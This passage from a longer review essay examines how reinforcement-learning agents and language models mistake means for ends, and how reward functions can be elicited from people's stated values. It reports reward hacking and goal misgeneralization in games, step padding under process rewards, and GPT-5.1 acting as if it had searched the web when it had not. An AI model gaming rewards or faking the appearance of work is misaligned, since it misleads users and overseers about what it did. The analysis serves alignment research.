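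### Agents that stayed with the means

Programs got stuck in this way long before anyone proved a theorem about it. Marklund and colleagues recount three cases, two of which are described here. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to steer a bicycle towards a goal, and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal and collect reward indefinitely without arriving. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat-racing game in which a program earned reward for hitting targets along the course. The program drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap.

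People had written those two reward functions by hand. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key needed to complete the level. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The game had both properties of a vulnerable environment, because completing the level ended the game and all further reward, and the program could stand on the top rung indefinitely.

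In another game, *Private Eye*, the program moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and only sometimes jumped up to make the arrest. This case is less clear because some of the jumps narrowly missed, which suggests that the learned reward function also rewarded almost catching the suspect. That would be an ordinary error about what counts as success, not a confusion of means and ends.

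An agent can mistake a means for an end even when its reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes containing keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Some agents even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys they already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

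Langosco and colleagues say the agents learned to gather as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They think this may be because the agents encountered keys more often than rewards, and gathering keys had worked well. It is hard to tell whether such an agent values keys or only has a habit of fetching them, and the same is true of people who persist with a means. Either way, what the agent learned matched the true reward in training but stopped matching it when the supply of keys changed.

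More varied training may help. In another of their games, the agent learned to run to the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always was, and usually ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error. Variety helps here for the same reason as watching Alice under different dynamics.

### Language models and rewarded steps

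Similar behaviour has since appeared in language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a simplified boat race into text. The boat earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles around a track, and the researchers separately scored its progress around the circuit. In one run GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, kept stepping onto a single arrow tile and back off. It continued even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

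Çağatan and Zhao call the loop reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designer intended. But the loop earned GPT-5-mini an average reward of only 9.4, while the model that completed laps collected 24.1. The prompts also described neither the goal nor the rewards, so some failures may have come from a lack of information about the task. When the researchers told a third model to complete laps, its progress score rose from −9 to 22, which was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction. Their training experiments provide stronger evidence, because the gap between reward collected and intended performance grew when they trained smaller models directly on the reward.

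Developers can themselves confuse means with ends when they train models to reason. Some use a process reward model, a program that scores each step of a solution so that the model in training gets feedback before it reaches an answer. A good step is a means to a correct answer. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that when they added up the step scores in the usual way, a model learned to write preliminary thoughts and never solve the problem. Those thoughts scored well, while attempts at a solution risked a low score. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average score on mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

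The remedy was to judge a solution by its worst step. If each preliminary thought scores 1, ten of them add up to 10, but their minimum is still 1. Adding steps can never raise the score, so a model gains nothing by repeating a means. This kept training stable for much longer, but a model trained only on step scores began to fail again after about 270 updates. In failures of this kind, models gave replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", which the process reward model scored highly.

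In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) report a failure they call step inflation. In one version of their training, the share of steps that a judging model marked correct made up 40% of the reward, and its verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. The model being trained learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A failed solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the model pads it until 19 of 20 steps are correct, the solution is still wrong but earns 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. When the researchers instead divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

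At least one such failure reached the public. GPT-5.1 learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking" and traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Searching is a means to a well-founded answer, but the bug rewarded the appearance of searching. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues still found the behaviour in a later model, GPT-5.4, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns of conversation, compared with the 1.7 they had forecast.

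### When an end counts as a means

Alice spends an afternoon a week in her garden, where she grows some of her own vegetables. Her assistant concludes that she gardens only to get vegetables, so it orders a delivery and hires someone to pave over the beds. She now has the vegetables and a free afternoon, but she has lost something she loved doing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vegetables are worth 4 to her, an afternoon of gardening is worth another 5 in itself, and the best other use of the afternoon is worth 2.

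| | True worth | Worth according to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, with home-grown vegetables | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| A delivery and a free afternoon | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The assistant's reward function assigns the correct values to vegetables and free time. Its only error is to omit the value Alice places on gardening itself, which makes a loss of 3 look like a gain of 2. The error did no harm before deliveries were available, because gardening was the only way to get the vegetables and the assistant would have protected it for that reason.

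*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to things that a reward function omits. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and score higher.

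Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The figures below follow from those rules, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

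| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the service improves by both measures, because it started with too little revenue and engagement. A designer who checked it at this stage would reasonably be pleased. Later, every further gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the service ends up worse than it started.

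Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the true total can fall without limit. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, because each extra unit of an attribute is worth less compared with what the robot gives up for it. The second condition limits how far the result applies to Alice's garden, because her gardening can't fall below zero hours a week. The most she can lose is what gardening was worth to her. Omitted attributes such as health, friendship or trust could fall much further.

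The model also assumes that the robot can trade any attribute for any other. An assistant that can only order groceries has few ways to sacrifice Alice's friendships for lower grocery prices, so its reward function could omit friendship and do little damage. As the assistant gains control over her calendar, messages and money, it can affect more of the things its reward function omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two protections. The first is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. An assistant following this rule would order the delivery only if it could leave the garden alone. But the rule is hard to apply, because the assistant has to avoid disturbing things that nobody has listed. The second is to let the person revise the proxy often, putting in whatever matters most to them at the time. This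 works if the robot changes things slowly and doesn't waste resources. In their model, combining the two protections eventually leads to the best possible state. But Alice could revise the proxy in time only if she noticed what she was losing before the concrete was poured.

### When rewarding a means does no harm

Developers keep rewarding means because it often works. Cheng and colleagues trained models by scoring each step of a solution and judging the whole solution by its worst step. These models needed about 30% as much training to reach the same accuracy as models rewarded only for correct final answers.

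Langosco and colleagues cite work by Satinder Singh and others showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more true reward if they are trained on a proxy. They compare this with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. An animal probably couldn't work out how each meal would affect its number of descendants quickly enough to survive, so it does better if it simply wants food.

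Whether a reward for a means is harmless depends largely on whether the agent can collect it repeatedly. Potential shaping prevents this, so riding a bicycle in circles around the goal would earn no net reward. Sometimes the environment prevents it instead. In the three-state model, if the agent could always leave the common state in a single step, even a proxy consisting entirely of value would lead to the right behaviour when $M$ is 20. Holidays would be so frequent that the agent would have no reason to prolong the planning.

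Keeping the true end in the reward also helps. Cheng and colleagues used step scores throughout but supplied correct answers for only a tenth of their problems. Their best model averaged 53.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 49.3% using step scores alone and 48.3% using only correct answers, supplied for every problem. Training also stayed stable, presumably because the few known answers reduced the reward for steps that led nowhere.

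Rahman and colleagues got a similar benefit without rewarding individual steps. Their judging model examined every step but gave one verdict on the whole solution, and the reward depended only on that verdict. The model trained with this reward averaged 47.4% on six tests, against 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answers. A developer can therefore use information about the means to judge the end better without rewarding the means themselves.

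These successes come from mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong and the link between good steps and correct answers doesn't change. The links between Alice's means and her ends do change, so rewarding an assistant when she eats vegetables may help it learn quickly now but mislead it later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, warns that each such extra reward gives the model another thing to exploit. Rewarding a means is therefore safest during training, on a task with a known goal, when someone can check the final behaviour against that goal.

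### Which mistake costs more

When an agent treats a means as an end, the failure is usually easy to notice. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, and Alice would soon ask why she had spent three months planning a holiday. The opposite mistake is harder to notice because an assistant that treats an end as a means looks efficient. It delivers the vegetables, saves an afternoon and reports an improvement on everything it measures. This probably explains part of why there are many observed cases of loops, while the evidence for omitted ends is mostly theory and plausible examples. That difference doesn't show that omitted ends are rarer.

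The two mistakes also cause harm in different circumstances. Treating vegetables as an end harms Alice when they stop improving her health, or when a tablet would give her the same benefit. If the assistant treats gardening as a means, the harm comes only when a substitute for gardening becomes available. An assistant that keeps to her usual routine may make both mistakes for years without harming her, so its good record would not be evidence that it had classified anything correctly.

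When the assistant is unsure, it can compare how much the person would lose from each mistake. In the garden example, if Alice values gardening for its own sake, she loses 3 a week when the assistant replaces the garden. If she gardens only for the vegetables, she loses 2 a week when the assistant keeps it, because she misses the better use of her afternoon. If both decisions are equally easy to reverse, the assistant should keep the garden whenever the chance that gardening is an end is above 40%, the point where the expected losses are equal (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

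But the decisions are rarely equally easy to reverse. If the assistant keeps a garden that Alice doesn't want, she loses 2 units of value before it corrects the mistake next week. If it paves over one she loves, and a new garden takes 100 weeks to establish, she loses 300. So it should keep the garden unless it is more than 99% sure that she gets nothing from gardening itself. Asking her would do less harm than either mistake.

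Mistaking a means for an end is the worse error when the means is unpleasant and the end is rare. Treating Alice's holiday planning as an end would leave her with an endless chore and no holidays, which is the worst outcome in the three-state model. If the assistant instead overlooked a small pleasure she took in planning, she would lose a little enjoyment but still go on holiday. Keeping every means just in case would therefore be a poor general rule.

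Greater capability makes both mistakes more dangerous, because a more capable agent is better at finding loops and shortcuts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that this will change if sufficiently capable systems pursue fixed objectives defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, a system that acts at random is too incompetent to do much harm, but a highly capable one tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

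Their argument covers any error in the objective, so it doesn't show whether confusing means with ends or omitting ends would do more of the damage. It also depends on the objective staying fixed, but Alice can still tell her assistant to stop ordering deliveries. As long as it follows that instruction and the garden is still there, she loses only a few afternoons to its mistake.

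## Asking why in order to build a reward function

Correcting an assistant after each mistake works badly when one is hard to undo, so it would help to establish Alice's ends before the assistant acts. Decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on difficult choices, have long asked "Why is that important?" for a similar purpose. Researchers have recently begun to turn the answers into reward functions.

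### Means objectives and fundamental objectives

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out this approach in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. He advised people facing a decision to work out what they want to achieve before looking at their options, the reverse of what they usually do. They write down every objective they can think of, then ask why each one matters. If an objective matters because it helps to achieve something else, it is a means objective, and they add the other thing to the list. Fundamental objectives are the basic reasons for caring about the decision at all.

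Keeney also used two diagrams to keep an objective's parts separate from its causes. One breaks each fundamental objective into its components, and the other shows which means lead to which ends. For someone who wants a good game of tennis, playing well would go in the first diagram and practising the week before would go in the second.

Means objectives are useful for thinking up new options, but Keeney would score the options only on fundamental objectives. Using both kinds of objective in the score counts some benefits twice and penalises shortcuts. If Alice gives dinners marks for containing vegetables as well as for keeping her healthy, ice cream with a tablet that keeps her just as healthy scores worse than it should.

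A fundamental objective in Keeney's sense is fundamental only to a particular decision, so it is not always a terminal value. Alice can treat health as fundamental when she chooses dinner, since no dinner will change why she wants to be healthy. If she is deciding whether to take a dangerous job that she would love, she may have to ask what she wants her health for. This distinction hardly matters to a person making one decision, but it matters for a reward function that an assistant will use in many situations.

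The method also depends on people listing their objectives. In 2008 Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney reported three studies in which people listed their objectives for an important decision, then picked out the relevant ones from a longer list. They had left out nearly half of the objectives they later picked, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The longer list may have exaggerated the gap, because it is easy to tick an objective that sounds worthy. But even if half of the missing objectives were ticked for that reason, people would still have overlooked about a third of their real objectives. Asking why doesn't reliably fill the gap. If Alice mentions vegetables but not gardening, asking why she wants them will reveal that she values her health, but not that she enjoys growing them.

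### From a task to a reward function

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) adapts Keeney's approach for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists a task's objectives and asks why each is important, repeating the question until the fundamental objectives cover the task. In the paper's driving example, avoiding traffic becomes minimising time, avoiding tolls becomes minimising cost, and driving smoothly becomes minimising passenger discomfort.

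Asking why someone wants to avoid traffic can prevent mistakes, since a car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take an empty road that adds an hour to the journey. But some people hate sitting in traffic even when it is the fastest way, and rewarding the car for saving time instead would treat their end as a means. Saving time is also a means for most travellers. A route planner can ignore this because it only chooses roads. But an assistant that also manages Alice's calendar and ignores this might find her the quickest route to a meeting she could have held by phone.

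The designer next finds something measurable to stand for each fundamental objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds. Measuring everything would be expensive, so Shi and Knox draw a graph of which variables cause which and choose the cheapest set that covers all the ones that matter. They reason that someone who has measured all of a variable's causes doesn't need to measure the variable itself. A set therefore covers a variable if it contains that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set quickly.

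This step can bring means back into the reward function. Suppose Alice's ends are health and energy, and that eating vegetables leads to health, which leads to energy. Her health is hard to observe during training, and in such cases Shi and Knox suggest substituting a variable earlier in the causal chain, so vegetables enter the graph. Suppose also that counting vegetables takes 1 unit of effort, asking about her energy takes 3 and measuring her health takes 5. The covering set that takes the least effort is then vegetables alone, so the assistant earns reward only for vegetables, which are a means. Shi and Knox also let designers add rewards for earlier variables when the system has too little to learn from, which is the usual reason for rewarding a means.

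This stage can also leave an end out of the reward function. Shi and Knox observe that trip time and collisions affect each other. They remove this cycle by keeping only the link from time to collisions, because a designer can measure time first. If the graph contained no other cause of collisions, any set that included trip time would already cover them, and the reward function would have no term for collisions. A sensible designer would notice the omission, but the algorithm would not prevent it.

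The last step sets the weights by asking which of two invented outcomes a person prefers. If Alice would rather have one more point of health than two more of enjoyment, health must have more than twice the weight of enjoyment. The next question tests a ratio near the middle of those that remain, so the range of possible weights narrows quickly. But the procedure treats every answer as certain, so one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights.

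Because the outcomes are hypothetical, the designer could ask Alice what she would give up for five more portions of vegetables a week with no change in her health. If she would give up nothing, vegetables should have a weight of zero. But the designer can ask this only if the reward function includes both vegetables and health, and the previous step would have dropped health as redundant.

Shi and Knox report no experiments on any of these steps, so they leave open whether two designers who asked why about the same task would reach the same fundamental objectives.

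People can also give reasons while they compare options. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 choices between pairs of routes for a simulated robot, along with labels for the reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network learned to predict both the choices and the labels. The robot reached its goal in 77.5% of runs when the learned reward was added to the ordinary task reward, compared with 67.5% for the task reward alone. The reasons may not have contributed to that gain, because the robot trained on the task reward alone had no human feedback. The labels also don't show whether a reason is an end, since a shorter path is usually a means of arriving sooner.

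### Language models as stakeholders

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, ran experiments with language models in place of people. In their method, EARS, one copy of Google's Gemini 3 plays a stakeholder, someone whose wishes the system should serve, and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from a task, discard whatever the system couldn't measure, and write a short program to measure each remaining objective. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two objectives, selects the pairs whose answers would be most informative, and learns the objectives' weights from preferences between the outcomes. The system never has to act in the real environment, which is useful when a bad trial could hurt someone.

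The researchers tested EARS in simulations of setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling a group of self-driving cars on a motorway. For each task, they treated two existing reward functions as the truth. In one test, a language model read a detailed description of the true function and stated the preferences. The baseline was a language model that wrote a reward function directly from the same description.

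The score measures how closely the learned and true functions agree about which of two simulated runs is better. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for complete disagreement. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.84 means the two functions agree on 92% of pairs.

| What the true reward function favours | Writing it directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, mild and stable rules, no tightening while infections are low | Near 0 | 0.32 |
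| Pandemic: the same, without the last condition | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: low health risk and little insulin | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes: low cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS helped most on the first diabetes function and hardly at all on the first traffic function. With a plainer description, of the kind a careful person might write, it still scored 0.85 on that diabetes function, compared with 0.27 for the baseline, but about 0 on that traffic function, where the baseline also scored 0.27.

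In a separate test, EARS scored 0.73 on the first pandemic function, instead of 0.32, when 2,000 preferences came from the true function. The list of objectives was therefore probably adequate, and the language model's preferences were the weaker part. Learning from invented outcomes required no more preferences than learning from real runs.

These results support the way EARS sets weights, but they are much weaker evidence that it finds people's ends. The simulated stakeholder worked from a description of a formula that already listed everything that mattered, whereas Bond and colleagues' participants forgot nearly half of what mattered to them. Both pandemic functions also penalise strict rules in themselves, although many people dislike lockdowns mainly for what they do to incomes and friendships, so a method could reproduce such a function perfectly and still have learned a means rather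 than an end. The researchers compared the functions on runs from an unchanged simulator, so the scores don't show what would happen if a means stopped serving its end.

Hatgis-Kessell and her co-authors also ask whether people could judge invented outcomes that may be physically impossible, and they propose a study with experts in each field. For Alice, the most informative outcomes would include impossible ones, such as perfect health with no extra energy.

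### Interviews about what is meaningful

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to exclude preferences that are only means to an end from the answers real people gave. They adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may look for one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

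A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions a user might ask ChatGPT, about abortion, parenting or the weapons used in the 6 January 2021 riot. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, then what the participant paid attention to when making similar choices. It had instructions to check that these criteria weren't merely instrumental before summarising them on a "values card". Participants also judged whether characters in stories written by GPT-4 had become wiser after moving from one value to another.

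The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The combined results formed a network of 85 values, with 100 links from less wise values to wiser ones. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the final network was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

This is good evidence that people accept the process, but not that the cards contain only ends. The researchers did not test how accurately the chatbot filtered out means, and one of their examples suggests that it missed some. Two of the cards about parenting concerned instilling discipline and igniting curiosity. Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. The researchers explain that both serve the same good, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity serves it more effectively. By that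 explanation, both values are at least partly means, even though they passed the check.

People's approval of their cards is also weak evidence of accuracy. When two cards seemed to express the same value, the researchers merged them, so some participants got a card based on someone else's interview. Of those asked, 95% felt the merged card represented them well. They may have shared the value, but people who readily accept a card written for someone else might also accept one that is slightly wrong.

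In the one full transcript the researchers published, the chatbot asks a Christian participant whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She replies that it does both, in almost the chatbot's words. *SparkMe* (2026), which grades AI interviewers, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the previous answer. The chatbot introduced the idea of confidence, so its question was leading by this definition.

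### Laddering by language model

Programs that conduct laddering interviews predate chatbots like ChatGPT. *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), an announcement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that a program called Ladderbot doubled the number of answers people gave and made them about 30% longer. Longer ladders aren't necessarily more accurate, since people can invent reasons to satisfy a persistent interviewer.

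Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *LadderTeam*, ran 216 interviews in which language models questioned scripted respondents about software faults. The respondents gave a new answer only if the question built on their previous one, and otherwise repeated themselves. Because the script contained the correct end, the researchers could check whether the interviewer had found it, which nobody can do with a real person. The interviewer reached what the program accepted as an end in 99.1% of interviews, but it was the right one in only 81.0%. When it was wrong, the interviewer had usually mistaken an intermediate reason for the final one. When respondents were terse, repeatedly asking why found the right end in only 72% of interviews.

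The "values" at the top of these ladders were software requirements, such as a column missing from a table, so the figures don't apply directly to people's ends. But they show that counting completed ladders is misleading. GPT-5.5 sometimes found every correct ending by asking repetitive questions. Real people tire of this, and *InterviewPlayground* quotes a participant who told an AI interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question".

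*Can AI interview?* (2026) compared trained human interviewers with a language model in text-chat interviews. On a five-point scale for specificity, answers averaged 3.8 with the humans and 3.6 with the model. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of half a point. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same interviews, adds that the model collected more text overall because it wrote its questions faster. A confabulated reason can be very specific, and neither result shows which interviewer was more likely to lead people to an answer. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people laddering interviews with both kinds of interviewer and count how many rungs the interviewer mentioned first.

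*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that an AI interview costs about a fifth as much as one conducted by a human. An assistant could therefore interview Alice again whenever her circumstances change, which would also show whether her answers are stable.

Even a good interview may not predict what people choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each about their values, fears and ways of coping. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. Another model, GPT-5, predicted 40.0% of their answers after reading the interviews and 39.2% without any information about the participants. Guessing the most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. Personalized follow-up questions did no better than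 fixed ones.

Su and colleagues had a different language model audit 453 wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the person's interview that favoured their choice over the alternatives. People had described what they cared about in general, but not how they would trade one thing against another. The interviews didn't use laddering, and choosing dinner is different from resolving a moral dilemma, but the result is still a good reason to follow an interview with direct comparisons, as Shi and Knox propose. Su and colleagues also recommend asking about forced trade-offs, though four fixed questions that partly did this didn't improve their predictions.

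### Testing what an interview suggests

An interview can suggest what Alice's ends are, but an assistant still has to test this by finding out what she wants when a means no longer leads to its end. An example with invented numbers shows how the assistant could combine the interview and the test.

Alice cycles to work. Her assistant calculates that if she took the train and went for a short run in the park instead, she would be just as fit and would save time worth 2 a week to her. But if she also values cycling for its own sake, at say 6 a week, the switch would leave her 4 worse off.

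The assistant first asks why she cycles, and she says it keeps her fit. It then shows her some reasons other people give, and she adds fresh air. Bond and colleagues' studies support using a list, because people recognised many objectives they had failed to mention. There is less evidence for asking why, a method known as laddering, because its reliability is largely untested. The assistant therefore treats fitness and fresh air as a first guess at her ends, and assigns a 30% chance that she also wants cycling for its own sake.

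Next it asks whether she would still want to cycle if the run kept her exactly as fit and gave her as much fresh air. She says yes. This is only modest evidence, because she may not believe the premise and may be wrong about herself. Suppose that people who value cycling for its own sake say yes 80% of the time, and that others say yes 40% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives

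$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.46$$

Then Alice's office starts a lunchtime running club in the park. She joins, and soon agrees that cycling adds nothing to her fitness, but two months later she is still cycling. The assistant checks that she isn't doing it to save the train fare. Suppose 90% of people who value cycling for its own sake would continue, and 30% of the others would out of habit. The chance that cycling is an end for Alice rises to 72%.

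| What the assistant has to go on | Chance that cycling is an end | Average weekly gain from replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| The interview | 30% | 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Her answer about the run as well | 46% | −0.8 |
| Her behaviour after joining the club as well | 72% | −2.3 |

If the assistant had relied on the interview alone, it would have recommended the train. Of the evidence it used, Alice's behaviour has the most support from research. Cao and colleagues proved that watching a person under different dynamics can reveal their rewards, and de Wit and colleagues' participants largely stopped working for outcomes that had lost their value. But the proof assumes that people are noisily optimal, and the experiments lasted only hours or days. The calculation also treats her answer and her behaviour as independent evidence. If she likes to think of herself as a cyclist, that could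 explain both, and 72% would be too high.

The assistant shouldn't treat a 72% probability that cycling is an end as certainty. Suppose Alice moves to an office further away, and the time she would save by taking the train is now worth 5 a week. Replacing cycling would leave her 1 worse off if it is an end and 5 better off if it isn't, an average gain of about 0.7. An assistant that had recorded cycling as an end would still advise her to ride, whereas an assistant that had kept track of its uncertainty would recognize that the decision had become close. It would ask her again or suggest a fortnight on the train, which she could easily reverse. The assistant should also store the two possible reward functions separately instead of averaging them, so it can revise their probabilities when another link changes.

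The percentages for how much each answer or observation reveals are the weakest part of the procedure, because they are guesses. Researchers could estimate them by teaching people a reward function, as Knox and colleagues did with their delivery game, so that the researchers know which of a player's wants are means. They could then interview the players, ask what they would do if the link between a means and its end failed, and then break that link. This would show how often people say they would still want something but then abandon it. The error rates might differ for ends that people have held for years, but they would be a better starting point than guesses.
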